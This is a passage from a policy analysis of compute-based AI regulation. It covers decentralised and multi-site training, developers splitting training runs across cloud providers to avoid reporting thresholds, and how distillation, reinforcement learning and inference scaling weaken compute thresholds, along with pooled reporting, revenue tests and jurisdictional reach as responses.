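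Pluralis-8B's developers instead divided the model itself into seven stages and gave each participant one stage, so no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. They compressed the signals passing between stages about a hundredfold. In total, 330 machines took part over 40 days, joining and leaving throughout. Most used consumer graphics chips. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as a conventional one on H100s.

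Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an early training run of a later and larger model than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion weights, at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest such run ever announced, but reports that it used only 48 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. At the 30% utilisation Cruz gives, 48 A100s would need more than three years to match Covenant-72B's total compute. The run is therefore better evidence that a model of that size can be split across the internet than that anyone has fully trained one that way.

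The network that hosted Covenant-72B has since moved to smaller models. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes the founder of its successor project promising a model with a trillion weights. By August 2026, the project had released a model with 10 billion weights, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

### How much further could it go?

Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used in the leading companies' runs grew about fivefold. If both rates continued, the runs over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could last another three to six years, depending on how many chips these projects can gather.

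Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate a ceiling on the size of a distributed training run. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 x 10^18 operations per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could do about 2 x 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of SB 1047's. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. That equipment is no use for training AI models, but $30 billion would pay for a data center capable of a training run of 3 x 10^27 operations, 30 times SB 1047's threshold.

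These two estimates differ mostly because people donated computing time to Folding@home, whereas Bitcoin pays those who run its machines. A decentralised AI project would therefore have to pay its participants well to get far past 10^26. It would also compete with companies that can use the same chips more efficiently in one building. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't be the obstacle, but that these projects are unlikely to match the leading companies' compute this decade. They could still produce strong models that anyone can download.

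Later stages of training are easier to spread out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, so the machines doing it need little contact with one another. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. An operator that hosted only the attempts would see inference and correctly report it as such. Lawmakers who set a training threshold therefore need to specify whether this work counts towards the total.

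### Why large companies join their sites

Large developers have ordinary reasons to distribute training, mainly that it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that training at a single site was reaching its limits because of power, permits and construction times. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data center, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were.

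Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would connect them. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, over lines carrying 6 million gigabits per second, so the plan doesn't need DiLoCo. Each step would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second. At worst, a 100-day run would take five days longer. The network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

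No one has done this at such a scale, but NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's software reduced the number and size of the gradients sent between them. Microsoft is building a network of AI data centers in several regions to train models across them. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single site when they can get enough power for one, because more sites mean more permits, more engineering and more that can go wrong.

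A regulator can't treat distributed training as a sign that a developer has something to hide, because developers also have practical reasons to use it. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly for reliability. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. When Douillard and colleagues simulated such a cluster, conventional training that could drop failed chips and carry on did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups of chips. The method also lets a company use chips that are idle overnight, or combine older and newer chips in the same run.

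### When do several sites count as one cluster?

A developer can't legally escape a training threshold by distributing the training run. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and the European Union's of 10^25 apply to the total compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Distributed training is a problem for cluster thresholds, because they depend on where one cluster ends and another begins.

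President Biden's executive order counted each data center separately, so Epoch AI's 23 sites would be 23 clusters under it. A company would still have to report all of them, since even the smallest would have about six times the threshold capacity of 10^20 operations per second. But the reports wouldn't show that the company could use all 23 for one training run. To learn what a company can train, a government would also have to ask how its sites are connected.

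SB 1047 defined a cluster by link speed rather than by building, so Epoch AI's 23 sites would probably count as one cluster. It is debatable, though, whether a cable across several states is the "data center networking" that the bill required. If it is, the definition could cover much more than legislators intended. Cloud companies have fast lines between most of their sites, so a company with dozens of small data centers might count as operating one very large cluster. If two companies joined their data centers with such a line, it isn't clear which would be the operator.

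The definition would miss sites that train one model over slower links. When legislators chose it, fast links were a reasonable sign that machines could work on the same training run. Low-communication methods make them a less reliable sign every year, and changing the 100-gigabit figure wouldn't solve the problem.

A better rule would count all the AI chips a company operates across its sites, regardless of how the sites are linked. It would also add up the chips each customer rents from a provider, so that someone renting from one provider in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon would have a single total. The provider can easily do this because it already bills that customer. The rule would cover some companies that have no single site capable of training a large model, but identifying their biggest customers isn't a heavy burden.

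### Who is the operator when volunteers supply the chips?

Kryś and colleagues distinguish training that one organisation coordinates across its own sites from decentralised training, in which many independent owners contribute chips. Operator rules fit decentralised training poorly. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run needed at least eight B200 chips. The roughly 160 chips used to train Covenant-72B had, in total, less than 1% of the speed in SB 1047's cluster threshold, so the bill's operator duties wouldn't have applied even if the whole run had been in one building.

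Decentralised training could also make a model harder to stop. If one operator withdraws its chips, the others can continue. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network without a central coordinator would have no obvious point for a government to intervene. No participant in Pluralis-8B's design holds the complete model, so seizing one machine would achieve little.

So far, though, these projects have had identifiable organisers. Pluralis controlled which machines could join its run, and its own services monitored the model and saved copies. Covenant's software selected which participants' updates to accept, and the updates passed through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Both projects published detailed accounts of their work. A regulator could therefore identify and contact the developer, at least until someone builds a network that needs no organiser.

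There are good arguments for leaving such projects alone at their present size. The projects let universities, small companies and individuals build models that only a few corporations could otherwise afford. Kryś and colleagues add that people could contribute private data without handing it to a central company. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and society develops good defences. That seems right for a model trained with a twentieth of the compute that triggers Europe's stricter rules.

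### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a job among providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from American banking, where banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. Kryś and colleagues explain that low-communication methods make compute structuring much more feasible, because clusters belonging to different providers no longer need a fast link between them.

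Suppose a law requires a provider to report any customer who uses enough compute for 10^26 operations, and a developer gets 40% of that amount from each of three providers. The developer has passed the threshold in total, but none of the providers has anything to report. Each has accurate records and may even know that the customer is training a model, but it can't see that the developer has two other copies of the model elsewhere and is combining all three.

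Kryś and colleagues think a provider might find clues that training is spread across providers by checking how much data a customer's machines exchange with the outside world, and with which addresses. But they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. Ansari also notes that workload classification becomes less accurate when training is spread this way.

Renting from several companies isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it would be strange for a company of that size to depend on a single supplier. A developer that splits a training run to avoid reporting by its providers must still obey any law that applies to its model, but the split removes the independent records that could show it had failed to report. Modelling suggests that developers could exploit this gap, but that doing so would be expensive.

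### What could regulators do about it?

The expense of splitting up a training run already does much to deter developers from evading regulation this way. As Kryś and colleagues point out, low-communication training lets developers arrange their chips differently, but it doesn't reduce the number they need. Because it is less efficient, they usually need more chips or more time. This could add tens of millions of dollars to a run that costs more than $100 million, while filing a report costs very little. Evasion would make financial sense for an ordinary company only if it expected serious trouble from a regulator. A government, or a developer that expected a regulator to forbid its project, might well pay the extra cost.

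The most direct remedy is pooled reporting. Each provider would tell a public body the verified name of every large customer and how many chip-hours it used, and that body would add up each customer's total. Providers wouldn't have to share customer lists with their competitors. The reporting level would need to be well below the training threshold. If it were a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, or 10^25 operations, a provider would report customers who used at least about 7 million H100-hours in a year. That is roughly 800 chips running continuously, and would cost $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. To train a covered model in a year while staying below that level at each provider, a developer would need more than ten providers, and few are that large.

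Pooling providers' reports works only if a customer's name matches across them, so providers would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer. Pooling would also have to address the Stored Communications Act, since providers would be reporting customer records automatically. SB 1047's approach, in which operators kept their records until the Attorney General asked for them, would be of little use here, because no single operator's records would give the Attorney General a reason to ask. Pooled reports also leave out chips that developers own themselves, which only a chip registry or an inspection would reveal.

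In the United States, splitting up cash deposits to avoid a bank reporting requirement is a crime, even if the money is legal. An AI law could likewise prohibit dividing a training run to avoid a duty. Prosecutors would have to prove the developer's purpose, which would be hard without internal messages or a witness, but the prohibition would at least make lawyers and executives more cautious.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a much stricter system, in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computation and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centers. One of Barnett's suggestions for distributed training is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Memory matters because DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model at every site. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips must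 store gradients and other running totals as well as the weights. For 72 billion weights that is about 1.15 terabytes, which is probably why Covenant-72B's participants needed eight B200s, with roughly 1.5 terabytes between them.

A memory limit would therefore restrict the size of the model that a small site could help train, however long it ran. The limit is less effective against methods like Pluralis's, which divide the model among participants, though these need more frequent communication. A memory limit would also affect many companies that only run finished models. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around a terabyte, so a business that wanted to run one on its own machines might need a monitored site. Memory would make more sense as a second test for who must register or report than as the basis for a ban.

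Barnett's other options are more intrusive. Governments could lower the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs. Barnett accepts that a competent adversary might avoid detection by internet providers. Watching everyone's traffic for signs of AI training is also close to what Mueller fears, and it would be disproportionate given the models people have trained over the internet so far. The stricter system would also restrict research on distributed training. It would be hard to restrict only evaders, since companies want the same methods to cope with broken chips and scarce electricity.

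Whistleblowers could help at much lower cost. Engineers have to divide the data, keep the sites synchronised and restart them when they fail, so several people would probably know that the separate contracts were for one model. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report violations or serious dangers, but its main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer, or someone at a cloud company who noticed that a customer's account didn't make sense, might not qualify. The law could be extended to protect them without any monitoring of customers.

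## Does computing power still show which models are dangerous?

Training compute is still a fair guide to which companies will build the most capable models first, but not to whether a particular model is dangerous. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, and they have found ways to improve a model that add little to its training compute. Both changes weaken thresholds based on training compute, but they weaken a duty less if it depends on how much compute a customer buys overall.

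In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom warned that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards didn't depend on what a model is used for, so a large model would have to meet strict standards even for simple tasks, while a small one could make critical decisions without meeting them. His message gave no example of a dangerous small model and no method for finding one, but he accepted that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

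### A measure of risk or a first filter?

Two months before the veto, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another number. A count of operations also doesn't distinguish a model with safety training from one without. Some known harms, such as leaking private data from the training text, get worse as models grow, but they already occur far below either threshold.

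Hooker's main evidence is the improvement in small models. On a public leaderboard, the best score for a model with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion.

These comparisons are based on the number of weights, whereas the laws are based on the number of operations. A developer can train a small model on much more text, so a model with few weights may still have used a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* instead compares two models that used about the same training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did substantially better on the MMLU exam than GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. So Hooker is right that the same number of operations produces more ability than it used to, even if the leaderboard alone doesn't prove it.

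Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker misunderstood what a threshold is for. They concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is exact. They argue that a threshold should only select which models a regulator examines, and that tests of what each model can do should then determine which precautions its developer must take.

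Other regulators also use a simple threshold to decide what needs closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, does a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Compute suits this kind of first check because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because a cluster operator can verify it without seeing the model.

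If a threshold is only a filter, a false alarm does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that when a rule only requires registration, covering too many companies just creates some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much more serious, because then nobody examines it. Newsom's objection is about missed models, so calling the threshold a filter doesn't answer it.

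The objection is strongest for specialised biology models. Heim and Koessler say that tools for tasks such as predicting protein structures generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and that data quality matters much more. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker notes that one model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a new kind of risk, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

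A cluster of 100 H100s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic can do 10^23 operations in about a month, for around $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Thousands of customers could afford that. A duty on the operators of very large clusters would do almost nothing to help find a dangerous model trained on so few chips. Other controls, such as rules for laboratories that make DNA to order, seem more promising.

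### The same ability for less compute

For general-purpose models, computing thresholds could become less reliable as better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, cites estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year.

Suppose a worrying capability takes 10^26 operations today. The time until it takes a tenth as many is:

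Years = log(10) / log(yearly reduction)

If the computing power needed falls 3-fold a year, it takes 1 / 0.477, or 2.1 years, to fall tenfold. At 60-fold a year, it takes 1 / 1.778, or about 7 months. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for 1,000 H100s to be enough. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision, they do about 3 x 10^24 operations in 90 days. A cluster of that size has 1% of the speed that SB 1047 set as its threshold for clusters.

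| Yearly reduction in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 operations | Until 1,000 H100s can do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 7.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 18 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 10 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it. The lowest figure in the table, from Gundlach in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, was estimated with the data and model size held fixed.

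The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pretraining. For each level of ability, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how fast the compute needed fell. A weighted average of these rates is 60-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold. MIRI's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

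Epoch AI's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but it acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, so there are few data points. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at other work, which would make progress look faster than it is. And 10-fold a year over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain, which is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better data.

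How soon a smaller cluster will be enough matters more to a regulator than what caused the gain. The broader estimates, which include better data and later training, are therefore more useful than Gundlach's 1.6-fold. Even at 3-fold, a training threshold that a legislature leaves unchanged for five years will miss models with abilities that required computing power above the threshold when it was set.

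Whether the threshold should therefore come down depends on which dangers the law is meant to address. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as building a model with that ability takes less compute. But it has to rise if the law is aimed at dangers nobody has seen before, because the leading developers use the same efficiency gains to build stronger models with even more compute. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, and Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving it in each direction.

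Efficiency gains may also help large developers more than small ones. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If other improvements follow this pattern, developers with small clusters benefit less from them. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, one hundred-millionth of SB 1047's threshold, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

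Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest past algorithmic advances. So new methods may well appear first on clusters that operator rules would cover, but once someone publishes a method, anyone can use it.

### Copying a larger model

Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one. The large model, called the teacher, writes answers or example texts, and the developer trains the small model, called the student, to reproduce them. These texts are usually better training material than raw web pages, so training the student takes fewer operations. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability and took 3% as much compute to train.

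Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from a law firm, explains how this could defeat the European Union's threshold. A developer could train a teacher with more than 10^25 operations and then a student that is nearly as good with fewer. The result depends heavily on what counts as training. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights writes a trillion tokens, and a student with 20 billion weights trains on them. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight and training on one takes about six, so:

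Writing the data: 2 x 10^12 x 10^12 = 2 x 10^24 operations

Training the student: 6 x 2 x 10^10 x 10^12 = 1.2 x 10^23 operations

The student model's training total is almost 18 times as high if it includes the computation used to generate its synthetic training data. According to Heim and Koessler, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act counts that computation. But if the student's developer got the data by sending questions to another company's model, it may not know how many operations the answers took. The cluster operators would see ordinary inference in one place and a small training run in another.

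CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of concern about the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators dropped the clause before the act became law. CSIS thinks they were right to, because developers could find other ways to make small, powerful models, which the clause would have missed.

Distillation still depends on someone first building a teacher model, which takes a large training run. A government that examined the teacher would know which abilities were likely to appear later in smaller models. That would give it some warning, but it could not stop people from training those models if the teacher's answers were available to everyone.

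### Reinforcement learning, and what to count

In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses o1 as its main example of the problem with compute thresholds. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Within months, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects.

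Heim and Koessler's paper is most outdated on this point. They recommended counting only pretraining, since later training usually took around 1% as much compute, and they didn't expect it to let a model skip several generations of larger training runs. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later stages took 10-20% of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning and similar methods on a smaller model. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

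Counting all the stages would fix part of this, but it raises other questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a stretch of training twice if it fails and has to be rerun from a saved copy, and whether an experiment that didn't improve the model counts at all. Some future models may keep learning while people use them, so their training totals would keep rising. AI systems also help to design new models. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, it isn't obvious whether a small model built to that design should be covered too. State legislatures could answer each question differently, and a developer just under a threshold would have good reason to choose the most favourable interpretation.

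A regulator could settle most of these points in a few pages of rules and accept some arbitrary answers, as tax authorities do. The more basic difficulty is that an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more or much less ability than one used for pretraining, so even a consistent total would be a weaker guide to the model's abilities than it was in 2023. Caputo (2025) makes a similar point about forecasting. While progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could track the resources going into them and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. They lose much of that warning if progress comes from other sources.

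### Letting a model think for longer

Developers can also improve a model's results without more training by using more compute for each answer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. Ansari found that the European, American and British rules on training compute place no obligations on inference.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break training thresholds altogether. Earlier research suggests that using ten times as much inference often helps as much as multiplying pretraining by somewhere between 3 and 10. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb that works in powers of ten:

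Effective power of ten = power of ten in pretraining + 0.7 x power of ten of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 x 10^26 operations, because the exponent rises to 24 + (0.7 x 4) = 26.8. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The law would still treat the model as small, because its training compute is a hundred times below SB 1047's threshold.

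Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which extra inference stops helping, and that getting past it takes skilled research. The gains are also largest for problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. That suggests the danger is greater for cyberattacks, where a model can test whether its code works, than for biological weapons, where someone has to run tests in a laboratory.

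Whether operators would notice heavy inference depends on how much computing it takes. A model with 100 billion weights needs 2 x 10^14 operations for a normal answer of 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times as much inference, the answer needs 2 x 10^18 operations, or about 84 minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour, that costs less than $3. A criminal with one very hard question would therefore go unnoticed under any operator rule. A company that wanted a million such answers a day would need about 58,000 H100s running constantly. A cluster of that size has more than half the computing power of SB 1047's cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, and exceeds the threshold in 8-bit.

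Regulating operators is still useful against dangers that come from running a capable model on a huge scale, such as thousands of copies doing AI research or searching for software flaws. Barnett makes the same distinction. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, but if it becomes dangerous only with a lot of inference, the clusters that can supply it may already be supervised. SB 1047's definition of a cluster would have included them.

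Ord notes that inference is easy to spread across many sites, so watching only the largest data centers would miss some of it. Operations per second is also an increasingly poor measure of a cluster's capacity for inference, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute of the same chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

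### How many models are over the thresholds?

According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data in May 2026 included three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, also relies on Epoch AI but gives a higher figure of at least 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. The gap shows how little outsiders know about training compute.

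The count for 10^26 is probably much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so $10 billion could pay for about 70 training runs of that size. Anthropic has very likely trained at least one model above the threshold, yet none of its models was among the three. A government that relied on public estimates would make the same mistake. Reports from developers, checked against operators' billing records, would correct it.

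The number of models above any fixed computing threshold will rise quickly in any case. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Sexton cites projections of 239 and 357 for 2030. Most of those models will be well behind the leading ones. Regulators could end up reading hundreds of reports on unremarkable models while a small and unusually capable one falls outside the rules.

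Hooker proposes combining a threshold that adjusts itself, for example by covering a fixed percentage of each year's models, with an index of several measures of risk. A percentage threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a developer wouldn't know in advance whether its model would be covered, and a regulator would need accurate compute figures for every model to work out which ones were. The threshold would also exempt a dangerous model if enough others that year were larger.

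### The largest developers still get there first

The best argument for continuing to watch compute is that the companies with the most capable models also tend to be among the largest users of compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but the claim has held up well when applied to companies rather than single models. In September 2026 the top three models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (166 points), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (162). By November, newer models from the same two companies held the top places. Both companies were among the three largest users of compute at the end of 2025.

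This doesn't prove that compute put them ahead, since rich companies can also afford the best researchers and data. But a regulator who only wants to know which companies to watch doesn't need to know why they are ahead. GPT-5 may have taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but it came from a company with an enormous amount of compute for experiments, data and reinforcement learning.

Smaller models and open-weight models (which anyone can download) trail the leading models fairly closely. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. Sexton's list of seven frontier models in May 2026 included DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, from companies outside the small group of American giants, though it didn't measure how far each was behind. The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of the lag. A developer with a tenth of the leader's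 compute has to wait until the same ability takes a tenth as many operations, which would be a year if efficiency improves 10-fold annually and about two years if it improves 3-fold.

A compute-based rule can mainly offer governments advance warning. If the largest developers must test their models and report what they find, a government learns about a dangerous ability some months before many others can reproduce it. It could use that time to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines. It should not expect the compute threshold to prevent others from gaining the ability.

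### Revenue, spending and tested ability

Lawmakers have started to combine compute with other triggers, or to replace it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reserve their main duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and the test spares universities and small firms. But revenue has little to do with danger, so a start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell yet could build a leading model and escape the main duties.

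Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies according to how much they spend each year on AI research or on compute. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because their products change too fast for rules on each one. A company-wide rule would also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a rival stealing a valuable algorithm. It would apply whether the company spent its compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning or failed experiments.

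The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses all of these measures. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a large developer as one that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, with the money counted over three years. For the strictest tier, the revenue and spending figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The low revenue test would catch most well-funded start-ups, but only those that had also crossed the compute threshold. According to the summary, officials could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to lower them if dangerous abilities became cheaper to develop.

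Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a definition without a compute threshold. His Secure AI Act, which the law firm King & Spalding describes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), would cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design and periodically revise the tests. Developers wouldn't need the National Security Agency's approval to release a model, but they would have to give the agency access at least 21 days beforehand or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

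This comes closest to what Newsom asked for, since a small model would be covered if it were dangerous enough. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, and a developer that would rather not know has a reason to test badly. The phrase "could be modified" is also very broad, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, as Ansari notes. Like the MONITOR Act, this approach would miss risks that arise inside the company, since the duty begins shortly before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that much of the value of regulation comes from learning about dangerous abilities before they are obvious, when researchers still disagree about how to measure them.

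| Trigger | Example | What it tends to miss | Can operators' records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train one model | SB 1047 | Distilled models and heavy inference | Yes, roughly |
| Developer's revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act | Rich companies with few sales | No |
| Spending on research or compute | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Small developers that copy the leaders | Yes, for rented compute |
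| Tested ability | Secure AI Act | Models that nobody tests | Hardly |

The EU's AI Act combines two of these fairly sensibly. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls under the stricter rules automatically, but its developer can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The European AI Office can also apply those rules to a model below the threshold if its abilities justify doing so. California considered a weaker version for SB 53, but legislators dropped it. Under that version, the Attorney General would have reported dangerous small developers to the legislature and waited for a new law.

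### Which trigger suits an operator?

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that identity checks by operators share the weakness of training thresholds, because SB 1047 applied those checks to customers with enough compute "to train a covered model". If the definition of a covered model no longer identifies dangerous models, operators will check the wrong customers.

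The criticism applies to SB 1047's wording, but a law could drop the reference to models. Heim and Koessler, who generally want thresholds only as a first filter, make an exception for identity checks at large compute providers, because a high enough threshold affects only a handful of companies. A duty could apply to any customer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on compute, whatever the compute is for. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 57,000 H100s running all year. An operator can get this from its invoices, and the figure would include the experiments, reinforcement learning and inference that a training total can miss. A regulator would still have to add up the invoices of customers who use several operators and inspect the accounts of developers that own their chips.

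Such a duty would mostly identify companies that governments already know about, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and occasionally one they don't. It would not find a student model trained on 100 chips. To deal with models like that, a government has to rely on testing them once they appear, laws against harmful uses, and whatever defences it prepared after a large developer first reported the same ability in its own model.

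## Can developers escape by using computers abroad?

Developers can partly escape a country's operator rules by training elsewhere, because a government can enforce such rules only against operators it has some power over. The largest developers would struggle to leave because they need chips that the American government can withhold, as well as gigawatts of electricity. A single large training run is much easier to move, and Chinese companies already rent a lot of compute outside China.

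### Which operators can a government reach?

A government has the most power over machines on its own territory, where it can send inspectors. It also has power over companies based there. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a cloud company must obey the laws of its home country and of each country where it has data centers. The American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, allows warrants for data that an American company stores abroad. Operator rules could work the same way, so an American law could cover a Microsoft data center in Ireland. Such a law would be harder to enforce abroad, though, and other governments may contest it.

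A single state has fewer options. California can regulate sites within its borders and companies that do business there, including the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. But the New Carlisle site is in Indiana and the Abilene site is in Texas. If an Indiana site served a customer from outside California, its operator could argue in court that California was regulating business unconnected to the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that kept pigs in very small spaces, even if the farms were in other states. However, that law applied to meat sold in California, and a training run in Indiana may involve no sale in California.

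California also lacks the power to control chip exports, which is the federal government's most far-reaching means of regulating data centers abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over advanced chips made in other countries with American technology. It can therefore set conditions for a Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia, as long as the company wants NVIDIA's chips.

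### Where are the computers?

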